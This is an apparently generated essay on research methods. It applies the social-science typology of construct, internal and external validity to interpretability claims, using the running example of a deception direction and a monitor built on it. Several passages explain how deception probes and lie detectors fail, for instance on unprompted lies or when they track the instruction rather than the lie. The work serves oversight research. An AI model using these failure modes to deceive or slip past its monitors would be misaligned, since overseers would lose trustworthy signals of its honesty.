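# Should interpretability claims establish construct, internal or external validity first?

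## Claims about model internals and the types of validity

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its results are causal claims that some part of the network produces or carries out a behaviour. Safety researchers want such claims because a model can behave well in every test and still behave badly later, and tests of its outputs do not show which internal computation to watch. Social scientists have spent decades classifying the ways causal claims go wrong. A researcher may mislabel the cause or the effect (a failure of construct validity), mistake a coincidence for a causal link (internal validity), or expect the link to hold where it does not (external validity). Methodologists have argued since the 1950s about which of these to settle first.

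Take a claim of the kind that a safety team might want to rely on:

> Direction *d* in a model's activations makes it deceive, so a monitor reading *d* will catch deception in deployment.

The sentence makes a causal claim and infers a practical one from it. The causal claim is that raising *d* makes the model deceive. The monitor needs something closer to the converse, that *d* is up whenever the model deceives. If the model can also lie without raising *d*, the causal claim can be true while the monitor misses those lies. A monitor can also work without a causal claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a safety filter only has to find information, and they describe a simple detector that identified a model's hidden bad behaviour almost perfectly but supported no causal claim. A causal claim is still useful because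 a signal that only correlates with deception in the laboratory may stop doing so elsewhere, and a causal role is some reason, though far from a guarantee, to expect the correlation to hold.

### How researchers find and test a direction

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Here *h* is the list for one token at one layer. A direction *d* is a fixed list of the same length, and the monitor uses the dot product *h*·*d*, a single number that measures how far the activations lie along *d*.

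To get *d*, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from *h*. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a typical recipe for deception. Researchers pair system prompts that encourage honesty or deception with completions from a dataset of factual statements, cut off the last five words of each statement, and train the probe on the activations at the last five tokens of what remains, all at a single layer. A cruder recipe skips the classifier and subtracts one average from another:

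*d* = mean(*h* | deceptive examples) − mean(*h* | honest examples)

A probe's high score on new examples is evidence that the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that a layer can carry leftover information that no later computation uses.

Testing for use means changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to some reference value. For a direction, that means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *d*:

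*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d* / ‖*d*‖²) *d*

If *d* makes the model deceive, removing it should make lying rarer. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, *h*′ = *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength, and should make lying more common. In activation patching, the researcher records the activations while the model lies on one input, copies them (or only their part along *d*) into a run where the model would otherwise answer honestly, and measures how far the second answer moves towards a lie.

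Circuits and sparse autoencoders matter less for this example but come up often in the literature. A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers say carry out a task together. A circuit for deception might specify which components write to *d* and which later ones read from it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite *h* as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. A researcher can use one to look for *d* without labelled lies, by finding a feature that is most active on deceptive-looking text and calling it the deception feature. There is reason to doubt that label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good reconstruction yields one workable set of features without establishing that the set is unique, and they cite work in which automatically written feature descriptions scored well even on random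 structure.

### Four ways for the claim to fail

The most widely used definitions come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's (2002) textbook on experiments in the social sciences, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. Its second chapter, *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, sets out four types of validity, one for each question a researcher has to answer when interpreting a causal study.

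Statistical conclusion validity concerns inferences about whether the presumed cause and effect vary together, and how strongly. Suppose the team steers with *d* on 100 prompts and the model lies on 7 of them, compared with 4 of another 100 prompts without steering. The difference is 3 percentage points and its standard error is about 3.2, so it could easily disappear if the team repeated the test. Researchers also commonly try many layers and token positions and keep the direction that performs best, which makes the problem worse because that direction tends to perform better on the prompts used to select it than on new ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) calls statistical validity the missing piece in this kind of work. It proposes treating each test as a sampling problem, in which researchers draw an input and an intervention, compute a score, and estimate the average score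 over the whole population of inputs and interventions.

The next question is one of internal validity, which in the 2002 definition concerns inferences about whether A and B, as the study manipulated or measured them, vary together because A causes B. The running example would fail here if an early layer registered the instruction to deceive, and this both raised *d* and, along a separate path, led to the lie. The probe would then be accurate even though *d* had no effect on the lie. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for a direction that predicts refusals. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases where success at detecting deception did not coincide with success at controlling it. Ablation is the obvious check, but a null result is not conclusive because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a redundant pathway may preserve the behaviour after the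 researcher removes the one under study.

Internal validity covers only the variables as the experimenters handled them, such as a particular list of numbers added at a particular layer and a particular grader's verdict on the output. Whether the list should be called "deception" is a question of construct validity, which concerns inferences from the particulars of a study to the more general concepts they represent.

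Deception probes have a well-documented problem of this kind. The usual training label is "the instruction was deceptive", and the label the monitor needs is "the model lied". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often the two agree. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate *p* under the honest instruction and at rate *q* under the deceptive one, then the labels agree at the rate

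½ [(1 − *p*) + *q*]

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, the labels match on 75% of trials. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, they match on all of them, which is the worst case for naming *d* because no accuracy score on such data can separate a lie detector from an instruction detector. In the experiments there, probes of this type did not consistently rank the model's actual lies. As a control, the researchers ran the probes on inserted responses that stated no value, so whether the model had lied could not vary. The probes still distinguished the two instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They find that the choice of instruction pair accounts for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, and that such pairs capture the intent to deceive more than any particular deceptive content. They also report that probes flagged some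 responses that were not deceptive.

The effect also needs an accurate name. A grader that counts false statements will label an honestly mistaken model deceptive. The 2002 definition also covers the people and settings in a study, so calling a batch of role-play prompts "deployment" is a construct inference too, and probably a poor one.

External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and measures. For neural networks, these correspond to different models, inputs and conditions, ways of intervening, and measures of deception. In the running example, pushing *d* might make the model lie on the team's trivia questions but not in a long business negotiation. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors derived from one dataset often lose their effect on related but distinct tasks.

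The monitor has a similar problem, because its reading must still correlate with lies in the new setting, whatever *d* causes there. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the same kind of statement appears in a chat. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a harder test, the benchmark Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models across seven datasets. On one of those datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, the only probe that detected the lies was one trained on the benchmark itself. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector performed near its ceiling on lies told under instruction but near chance on lies that the model told unprompted.

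That last result could be a failure of either external or construct validity. The detector's direction may track deception, but unprompted deception may look different inside the model, which would be an external failure. Or the direction may have tracked the instruction all along, in which case removing the instruction exposed an existing construct failure. Shadish and colleagues expect evidence about one type of validity to bear on another in this way. When a causal relationship differs between two operations that were supposed to represent the same construct, they conclude that the operations were never equivalent and that researchers should reconsider the labels.

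### Validity belongs to the inference

On the 2002 account, validity means the approximate truth of an inference, and a method cannot be true or false. It is therefore imprecise to call activation patching an internally valid method, or to say that probes lack internal validity. Even a randomised experiment does not guarantee a valid causal inference, because participants may drop out unevenly or the sample may be too small to detect the effect. Shadish and colleagues open their discussion with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The taps were real, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the people around it, which overturned the inference that it could do arithmetic.

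One steering experiment on a network can likewise support some inferences much better than others. "Adding 8*d* at layer 20 raised the rate of false statements on these prompts" may be close to certain. "*d* is the model's mechanism for deception" and "*d* will produce deception in next year's model" both go far beyond it. Joshi and colleagues make the same kind of distinction for refusal. A successful intervention supports the conclusion that intervening at that point changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack.

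Authors often leave the step from experiment to inference unstated. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers from four methodological strands and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions, the assumptions under which the data would settle the causal question. Instead, the papers tended to report a good score on some metric, such as the effect of an ablation, as if the score were itself causal support. The sample was small and hand-picked. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

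A design choice can also help one type of validity and hurt another. Shadish and colleagues give the example of standardising a treatment, which makes it clearer what the treatment is but makes the result less applicable to practical settings where treatments are not standardised. Training a probe on a single fixed pair of instructions similarly gives a clean contrast, but one that resembles few of the inputs a deployed model will receive. The order in which researchers address the four types matters because they often cannot improve all of them at once.

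### The labels have moved

Arguments about which type of validity comes first are old, and their terms have changed meaning over time. Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, and he and Julian Stanley kept it in 1963. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment made a difference in the specific experiment. External validity covered nearly everything else, including what to call the cause and the effect.

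Thomas Cook and Campbell went from two types to four in 1979, splitting statistical conclusion validity from internal validity and construct validity from external validity. Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, give two reasons for the construct split. One is that researchers almost never establish what a treatment stands for by random sampling, the method often recommended for generalising to populations. The other is that field experience had taught them how far a treatment as delivered can differ from the treatment as planned. The 2002 book adds the practical reason that the list of threats to validity had grown long and more headings made it easier to remember. It also redrew the border between construct and external validity, so that construct validity covered all labelling and external validity covered all variation in the causal relationship.

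| Question about a study | 1963 | 1979 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cause and effect vary together? | internal | statistical conclusion | statistical conclusion |
| Is the covariation causal? | internal | internal | internal |
| What should the cause and effect be called? | external | construct | construct |
| What should the people and settings be called? | external | unclear, usually external | construct |
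| Does the relationship hold for other people and settings? | external | external | external |
| Does it hold for other treatments and measures? | external | in the list of threats, not in the definition | external |

Campbell himself grew unhappy with the terms. In 1986 he proposed replacing "internal validity" with "local molar causal validity" and "external validity" with "proximal similarity". "Local" limited the inference to the contexts of one study, and "molar" meant that it concerned the treatment as a whole, without identifying which component caused the effect. Cook and Shadish report that neither name caught on. Meanwhile the psychologist Lee Cronbach was using "internal validity" for the inference from a study's samples to the categories they represent, which is close to construct validity in the 2002 scheme.

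What a ranking means depends on how the types of validity are defined. When Campbell and Stanley put internal validity ahead of external validity in 1963, they also put it ahead of naming the cause, because naming then counted as external. Under the 2002 definitions, "internal before external" no longer covers naming. Definitions can also determine the order by themselves. *A Revision of the Campbellian Validity System* (2020) puts construct validity before causal validity by defining a causal inference as an inference about constructs. Its "causal validity" therefore depends on construct validity and on statistical conclusion validity, and the validity of any generalisation depends in turn on causal validity. The 2002 definitions don't imply this order, since Shadish and colleagues hold that accurate labels are useful for internal and external validity but necessary for neither.

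### Four candidate answers

If we keep to the 2002 definitions, the dispute is about more than words. A team with the claim about *d*, a limited budget, and a decision to make about a monitor has to choose which kind of validity to establish first. Statistical conclusion validity can be treated here as part of internal validity, as it was until 1979.

If construct validity comes first, the team begins by finding out what *d* and the team's measure of deception actually represent, because a causal link between two misnamed things is of little use. If internal validity comes first, the team shows that changing *d* changes the model's answers, and only then asks what *d* represents and how widely the result holds. If external validity comes first, the team checks whether the relationship holds in deployment before refining a result that may exist only in the laboratory.

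The remaining answer is that no fixed order works for every claim. On this view, the type of validity to establish first depends on the claim and on how the team plans to use it.

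## What it means for one validity type to come first

"Internal validity comes first" could be advice about which test to run first, a point of logic, a spending priority or a rule about what a researcher may conclude. A team studying direction *d* can accept any one of these and reject the other three.

| Sense of "first" | What it settles | "Internal validity first" for direction *d* |
|---|---|---|
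| Order in time | Which test to run first | Steer with *d* before studying what it represents or trying other models |
| Logical dependence | Whether one inference can hold, or anyone can judge it, without another | *d* cannot count as a cause of lies in deployment unless it causes them in the experiment |
| Order of sacrifice | What to give up when the budget won't cover everything | Drop extra models before dropping controls |
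| Gating | Which conclusions a researcher may draw | Don't write "causes" until an intervention has changed the rate of lying |

Part of this distinction comes from Persson and Wallin (2015), *The (misconceived) distinction between internal and external validity*, which separates temporal from epistemic priority. Temporal priority means that researchers draw conclusions about the experiment before they draw conclusions about the wider world. Epistemic priority means that they cannot know about the wider world until they know about the experiment. Persson and Wallin report that methodology textbooks often assert both together.

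### Why none of the four implies the others

Research on smoking shows that the validity type studied first need not be the one that gates a claim. Shadish and colleagues report that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer had already been found across different kinds of people, settings and times, and that this breadth led researchers to ask whether it was causal. They still had to answer that question. A safety team could likewise begin by running a probe over thousands of ordinary conversations and still refuse to call *d* a cause until it had tried steering. In practice, the order is rarely fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes interpretability work as sequential and adaptive, with researchers monitoring results, adjusting their test sets and looking for counterexamples as they go.

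Logical dependence is harder to judge because two similar claims have different requirements. "The effect of *d* in the small model carries over to the deployed model" can be true only if *d* has an effect in the small model. "*d* causes lies in the deployed model" can be true even if *d* has no effect in the small model, and a team with access to the deployed model could test it there directly. In *Synthese*, the philosopher Julian Reiss argues that people confuse the two. In his view, researchers need not establish a claim in an experimental model system before they establish it for the target, and the terms "internal" and "external" validity encourage people to think they must.

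Judging an experiment can even require knowledge from outside it. When psychologists ask people for probabilities, a suspiciously large number answer 50%. Persson and Wallin cite work suggesting that these people mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I don't know". A researcher unfamiliar with that usage will misread the answers. Persson and Wallin conclude that internal validity depends on external validity in this case. Under the 2002 definitions, it looks more like a construct validity problem, because the measure is mislabelled. The example still shows that researchers cannot always finish assessing an experiment before they study the world outside it.

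Suppose the dependence is real, and the team cares only about whether the effect carries over. That still doesn't fix the timetable, because the claim has two parts and the team can check either one first. Nor does it fix the order of sacrifice. Let *I* be the claim that *d* causes lies in the experiment, and *E* the claim that it also does so in deployment. Then

P(*I* and *E*) = P(*I*) × P(*E* given *I*)

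A tightly controlled experiment on trivia questions might give a team 0.95 confidence that an effect exists and 0.3 confidence that it carries over if it exists, so the team's confidence in both is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. A looser experiment on realistic tasks might give 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56. With the looser experiment, the team is less confident that the effect exists but about twice as confident that it exists and carries over.

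Social experimenters face this kind of choice when they decide how late to randomise. The usual advice, according to Cook and Shadish, is to wait until volunteers know what the treatments are and have agreed to accept either one. Fewer then quit because of the treatment they drew, which protects the comparison. But people who badly want one of the treatments may leave before the draw, making the sample less typical. The economists James Heckman and Joseph Hotz doubted the value of strong causal conclusions that apply only to people who don't mind which treatment they get, since believing in a treatment may be part of why it works. One remedy is to run a second, non-randomised study on people who choose their own treatment. An experimenter who randomises early to keep the sample typical gives external validity priority over internal validity when the two conflict, but can still decline to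 claim a causal effect if too many people drop out.

Cancer research separates sacrifice from gating more formally. Shadish and colleagues describe a phased programme at the US National Institutes of Health in which early studies use weaker designs and tolerate many false positives, so as not to miss a treatment that might work. Treatments that pass go on to later studies, which give internal validity higher priority to weed out the false positives.

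One type of validity can also be a gate, a test that a study must pass first, even when the other types don't logically depend on it. The What Works Clearinghouse, a catalogue of evaluations run by the US Department of Education, made randomisation the first hurdle in its 2008 standards. In *Context Matters for Size*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) imagine the head of a school for poor children in Brooklyn who asks the Clearinghouse for ideas. The Department would point her to randomised evidence from Boise, Idaho, and discount careful non-randomised research from schools much more like her own, even though that research could still be right. The gate determines only what the Department will endorse. It also doesn't determine how much effort to spend on each type of validity. An interpretability team could pass a gate for internal validity with one modest steering experiment and spend the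 rest of its money testing the claim more broadly.

Interpretability has no such gate, though some researchers want papers to report the information a gate would require. Lin and Liu propose that every paper state whether its claim is causal, name its strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. A paper could do all this and still rest on poor assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers, so a rule about who may use those words would let through claims of very different strength. It recommends that researchers specify the estimand, the exact quantity a method is trying to measure.

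### Strict rankings and weakest links

Suppose the team has three claims about deception and can build its monitor on only one. Somebody has scored each claim from 0 to 1 on each type of validity.

| Claim | Construct | Internal | External | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under a strict ranking, a team compares claims on the type of validity it ranks highest and looks at the next type only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. Pritchett and Sandefur call this a "lexicographic preference" and think much of development economics has one for internal over external validity. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, attributes a similar ranking to Campbell and complains that researchers who follow it replace the question that matters for policy with one they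 can answer precisely.

Given the same evidence, the team picks A if it ranks construct validity first, C if it ranks internal validity first, and B if it ranks external validity first.

A weakest-link rule selects the claim with the highest minimum score, which here is B. B also has the best average, at 0.60 against 0.57 for C and 0.53 for A. The weakest-link rule and the external-first ranking happen to agree on these scores. If the team adds a claim D with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the external-first ranking switches to D, while the weakest-link rule still selects B.

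The weakest-link rule suits a monitor that needs all three inferences to be right. If the scores are probabilities, the chance that all three are right is at most the lowest score, which is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. If the inferences are also independent, the chances are 0.09, 0.216 and 0.135. If they are not independent, B may not be the best choice. B's three possible errors could be distributed so that at least one always occurs, while A's could overlap enough to leave a 0.2 chance that all three inferences are right. But the team would need a reason to expect that pattern.

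Strict rankings can lead to silly choices. An internal-first team would prefer a claim scoring 0.90 on internal validity and 0.05 on external validity to one scoring 0.89 and 0.95. But strict rankings have the advantage of needing no common scale, because they compare construct scores only with construct scores, and internal with internal, whereas the weakest-link rule has to assume that 0.6 for construct validity is as good as 0.6 for external validity. Shadish and colleagues say that there are no accepted measures of how much of each validity a study has, and that they can think of no way to put the types on a single metric.

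The result can depend on that assumption. Suppose a harsher grader leaves A's construct score at 0.9 but cuts B's from 0.6 to 0.1 and C's from 0.5 to 0.05. The order of the three claims on construct validity doesn't change, so every strict ranking still gives the same answer. But the lowest scores for A, B and C are now 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so the weakest-link rule selects A. Shadish and colleagues suggest using the resources a team devotes to each validity type as an indirect measure of how much the team prioritized it, but those resources are a poor guide to whether the team succeeded.

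There are compromises between these rules. Pritchett and Sandefur consider a policymaker who has an experimental estimate from the wrong place and a possibly biased, non-experimental estimate from the right place, and who combines them:

estimate = α × (experimental, elsewhere) + (1 − α) × (non-experimental, here)

Suppose steering with *d* raises lying by 30 percentage points in a small model, while in the deployed model lies are 10 points more common when *d* is high. If α is the weight given to the experiment, α = 1 gives an estimate of 30 points and ignores the deployed model, while α = 0 gives 10 and ignores the experiment. A team that trusts both results equally sets α = 0.5 and gets 20. Justifying a value for α is hard, but a strict ranking also chooses one, either 0 or 1.

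### Prerequisite or trade-off?

Many social scientists believe that internal validity is a prerequisite for external validity, and many believe that increasing one usually reduces the other. Some believe both. The philosopher Francesco Guala asserted the first in 2003 and the second in 2005. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, argue that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

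They take a trade-off between internal and external validity to mean that a researcher can alter a given design to increase either one while reducing the other. It can't mean that every experiment is strong on one and weak on the other, because science has well-known experiments that are strong on both.

If an experiment without internal validity has no external validity at all, then giving up internal validity looks like a hopeless way to gain external validity. Giving up external validity to gain internal validity is also problematic. A design that lacks internal validity has no external validity to give up, and if internal validity makes external validity possible, increasing it should leave external validity unchanged or improve it.

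This works well if internal validity is all or nothing. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller list whether it comes in degrees among the questions that the literature has not settled. If it does, the two beliefs are compatible, as in the example where confidence in *I* fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and confidence that the effect carried over rose from 0.285 to 0.56. So the paper doesn't show that the beliefs contradict each other, or claim that they must. But it gives anyone who holds both a reason to say how much internal validity is enough.

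In the rest of the paper, Jiménez-Buedo and Miller argue against the usual explanation for the trade-off, that experimenters gain control by making the setting artificial, and artificial settings resemble nothing outside. They consider several meanings of "artificial". If it means that people behave differently when they know someone is watching, artificiality reduces both types of validity. If it means that a laboratory game is a poor stand-in for trust or reciprocity, artificiality reduces construct validity without increasing internal validity. Sometimes critics have a particular procedure in mind, such as keeping the players anonymous. The problem then is that the experimenter has held one background variable, how well the players know each other, at a single value. With enough subjects, the experimenter could randomise across acquaintances and strangers instead.

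Field experiments can be artificial too. If researchers introduced money into a remote community that had never used it, the experiment would be stranger for the people involved than doing sums for cash in a laboratory.

Their main case is a field experiment from the late 1990s, in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. From week five to week seventeen, six of the centres fined parents who arrived ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness rose at the centres with fines and stayed high after the fines stopped. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation was that parents had previously worried about unspecified consequences, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

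Jiménez-Buedo and Miller find that this field experiment is neither weak on internal validity nor strong on external validity, contrary to the standard view of field experiments. The experimenters needed real lateness and a real, vaguely specified agreement between parents and staff, which they could manipulate much more easily in the field than in a laboratory. But the result might have depended on the size of the fine, the stress of collecting a child or local attitudes to rules, and Gneezy and Rustichini were cautious about generalising it. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller recommend repeating the experiment in varied settings to address doubts about either type of validity. Since the same remedy serves both, they conclude that the two do not trade off.

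That last step is too quick, because a change that improves both types does not rule out other changes that improve one and harm the other. Repeating an experiment also costs money, and Shadish and colleagues base the trade-off largely on limited resources. They add that organisations willing to accept random assignment are probably less typical than the rest. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dismiss such reasons as "entirely pragmatic in the least thrilling sense of the term". They may be right that the concepts themselves don't force a trade-off. But the team with direction *d* has a budget, and the order in which to sacrifice validity types matters only because budgets are limited.

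The psychologist David Trafimow goes further and argues that internal and external validity can increase or decrease together. *A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* distinguishes more and less important senses of each and ties them to the theoretical, auxiliary, statistical and inferential assumptions behind a study. It argues that in the more important senses, where the aim is to test an underlying theory, there is no trade-off between the two. Auxiliary assumptions connect the words in a theory to what the researcher does and measures. For direction *d*, one such assumption might be that the "deceptive" instruction really makes the model deceive. If it doesn't, the experiment doesn't test a theory of deception in this model or any other, and a better instruction would improve both kinds of validity.

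This is plausible, but by the 2002 definitions such an assumption falls under construct validity. At least in this example, internal and external validity rise together because the team has fixed a construct problem, which gives some support to putting construct validity first.

### Small models and templated prompts

Interpretability seems to have its own trade-off between control and relevance. Researchers get control from small models and templated prompts, such as a stock sentence in which only the city name changes, and relevance from large models and natural inputs, such as real conversations. This comparison combines two choices, model size and type of input, that have different effects.

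If the team is steering, it runs each prompt twice, once with *d* added and once without, and keeps everything else the same, including any random numbers the model uses to pick its words. Any difference between the two answers then comes from the steering, whether the prompt is a template or someone's email. Natural prompts make the results noisier and make it harder to judge whether an answer is a lie, but they don't introduce another possible cause of the difference.

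Activation patching loses more without templates. When two template sentences differ by one word, swapping activations between them transfers mostly information about that word. Swapping activations between two unrelated emails can transfer topic, tone and much else. The swap still causes the changes that follow, but the team can no longer say what information it swapped. Templates here mainly help the team identify the cause, so the trade-off is between construct and external validity.

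Varied prompts can make it harder for a probe to learn the instruction instead of the lie, and they also look more like deployment. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller had this sort of case in mind, where one remedy deals with two problems.

Model size mainly affects the cost of an experiment. Adding a vector at layer 20 is equally exact in a small model and a large one, but each run on the large one costs more. Suppose the budget covers 10,000 runs on a small model or 100 on a large one, and about half the runs produce a lie. The standard error of the measured rate is 0.5/√*n*, or half a percentage point for the small model and five points for the large one. If statistical conclusion validity counts as part of internal validity, this is a trade-off between internal and external validity, and a bigger budget would shrink it.

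The value of a precise result on a narrow set of inputs depends on how much of the target population those inputs cover. Manski notes that an experiment on a known fraction of a population reveals something about the whole population even if nobody assumes that the result generalises. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the lies that a model tells in response to templated prompts, and such lies make up 20% of all the lies it tells in deployment. The monitor then catches at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all lies, and at most 98%, if it also catches every other lie. A rough test on a representative sample of lies would be far more informative if it put the figure between 50% and 70%. But if templated prompts accounted for 95% of the lies, the range would be 85.5% to 90.5%, and the controlled test would be more informative than the rough one.

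For a small model that nobody deploys, the fraction is zero and the range is 0% to 100%. If the team draws any conclusion about the deployed model from the small one, the team assumes that the two work alike.

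## The argument for internal validity first, and Cronbach's objection

Donald Campbell put internal validity first in the same 1957 article that introduced the term. He wrote that if a researcher has to give up either internal validity or representativeness, internal validity is "the prior and indispensable consideration". Persson and Wallin (2012) quote the passage in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, though they reject the ranking. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the *sine qua non*, meaning that an experiment cannot do without it. Shadish and colleagues say that this remark is among the most quoted in research methodology and that it gave internal validity priority for a generation of field experimenters. The priority seems to have lasted longer than that, since Breen and Pan (2026)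 observe in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research* that the "causal revolution" in economics and sociology has concentrated on internal validity and given external validity much less attention.

### Campbell's argument

Neither the 1957 article nor the 1963 chapter sets out the argument in steps. Put together from the two, it runs roughly like this:

1. The researcher is doing an experiment to find out whether A causes B.
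2. The researcher can learn whether A caused B in this experiment without first learning where else it does so.
3. If A might turn out not to cause B, knowing where A and B go together is of little use.
4. Design features that help with one of these questions often hurt the other.
5. The researcher can hope to settle whether A caused B in this experiment, but can never completely settle how far the relationship extends.

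So when a design can't protect both kinds of validity, the researcher should protect internal validity.

The argument for putting internal validity first rests mostly on the claim that knowing where a relationship holds is of little use if the relationship may not be causal. Cook and Shadish ask how theory or practice would advance if researchers found the limits of a relationship that later turned out not to be causal. Campbell and Stanley give an example of the problem. In 1940, a researcher named Collier tested a class of students before and after they read Nazi propaganda, with no comparison group. Any war news that reached the whole class could have produced the same change in scores. If other teachers had found that change in twenty more schools, they might only have learned where students had heard the news.

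The claim that only the causal question can be settled comes from a comparison with induction. Campbell and Stanley say that the question of external validity, like the question of how to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones, can never be completely answered. Campbell had made a related point in 1957 by comparing science to a bacteria culture, which grows only where growth is possible. To grow, science needs some way to choose between hypotheses, even very limited ones, and an internally valid experiment provides that.

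Campbell was telling researchers what to sacrifice within a single design when they have to sacrifice something, not how to divide their effort over ten years. Campbell and Stanley add that the ideal is a design strong on both types of validity, and that in research on teaching, generalisation to real classrooms is the "desideratum", the ultimate goal. Shadish and colleagues complain that readers almost always overlook that sentence. Campbell and Stanley also expected even a successful experiment to need replication at other times and under other conditions before anyone could treat the result as established.

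### Guala's stronger claim

The philosopher Francesco Guala goes further than Campbell's order of sacrifice. In *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, Guala (2003) argues that internal validity also comes before external validity in time and in knowledge. Guala thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a result holds outside the experiment until we are confident that it holds inside.

Guala's account of how results travel shows where the order of knowledge comes from. Medical researchers often reason from animals to people in four steps:

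1. People have disease Y.
2. Laboratory animals have disease Y.
3. In the animals, factor X causes Y.
4. So X causes Y in people too.

The premise that X causes Y in the animals is a claim about internal validity. If it is false, the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion, although researchers with good evidence from patients could still reach it directly. In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2019) objects to treating the argument from experiment to target as the standard way to reason about a target.

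Guala also argues that a researcher can establish what caused a result in one experiment, even if that cause doesn't have the same effect elsewhere. Suppose a psychologist thinks that treatment A produced response B, when the participants were in fact reacting to C, their sense of what the psychologist wanted. Outside the laboratory, neither A nor C regularly accompanies B. If causes are just general regularities, "A causes B" and "C causes B" fail in the same way. Guala thinks scientists are right to treat the two claims differently, because C did cause B in the experiment and A did not.

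Hammersley (1991), in *A note on campbell's distinction between internal and external validity*, calls this separation a false assumption, arguing that discovering a causal relationship is inseparable from asking whether it applies to other cases. Persson and Wallin agree for several traditional concepts of cause, and their wider case belongs with the arguments for external validity.

Guala's definition of internal validity makes the separation harder to defend than Campbell's does. Campbell asked only whether the stimulus made a difference, while Guala requires the experimenter to properly understand the laboratory system, including its main causal factors and how they interact. It is less plausible that a researcher could reach that understanding before learning anything about the world outside the laboratory.

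In Guala's main example, internal validity did come first. Economists found that many people choose one lottery over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Experimenters first checked whether their ways of eliciting preferences were reliable, and only then asked whether these "preference reversals" appeared in other settings. But research on smoking and lung cancer took the opposite order, as the previous section described, and still reached a sound causal conclusion.

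Which order is better in practice depends largely on cost. Suppose a team will drop a claim as soon as it fails either of two tests. The causal test costs *c* and the claim passes with probability *p*. The other test, which checks whether the correlation also appears in the target setting, costs *g* and the claim passes with probability *q*. If the results are independent, the expected costs are

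causal test first: *c* + *pg*

generality test first: *g* + *qc*

and the causal test should go first when *c*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *g*/(1 − *q*). With *p* and *q* both at 0.5, a causal test costing 10 and a generality test costing 40, starting with the causal test costs 30 on average and starting with the other costs 45. If somebody has already collected data from the target setting, so that the generality test costs only 2, the figures become 11 and 7 and the order flips. Guala's timetable is good advice when the causal test is cheap or the claim is likely to fail it. It isn't a general truth about inquiry.

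### Cronbach's notation

Lee Cronbach replied to Campbell in a 1982 book on evaluating educational and social programmes. He used letters to stand for units, treatments, observations and settings, in a notation that separates what a researcher did from what the researcher draws conclusions about.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for direction *d* |
|---|---|---|
| utos | The particulars of the study | 200 trivia prompts, adding 8*d* at layer 20, one grader's verdicts, one test set-up |
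| UTOS | The categories that those particulars represent | Factual questions, "making the model deceptive", "lying", laboratory chat |
| \*UTOS ("star-UTOS") | Categories that clearly differ from anything in the study | Business negotiations, other ways of inducing deception, lies of omission, deployment |

Campbell's internal validity concerns only the link between the small *t* and the small *o*, which here means whether adding 8*d* changed this grader's verdicts in these runs. Cronbach used "internal validity" for the step from utos to UTOS and "external validity" for the step from UTOS to star-UTOS. Cook and Shadish point out that his internal validity included everything Campbell had counted as external.

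The disagreement was therefore partly about words. But the notation also shows how narrow a claim Campbell had put first, since it uses capital letters for nearly everything a reader would want to take away from a study.

### "Trivial, past-tense, and local"

Cronbach's first objection, which Shadish and colleagues quote at length, is that Campbell's internal validity is a property of "trivial, past-tense, and local statements". Cronbach says that in a single experiment, a researcher has applied a partly specified manipulation, under conditions that the report only partly describes, and has seen something happen. He argues that calling the manipulation a "cause" adds nothing. For the steering experiment, we could then say only that those runs, with that list of numbers added, contained more false statements, which is hardly a finding about deception.

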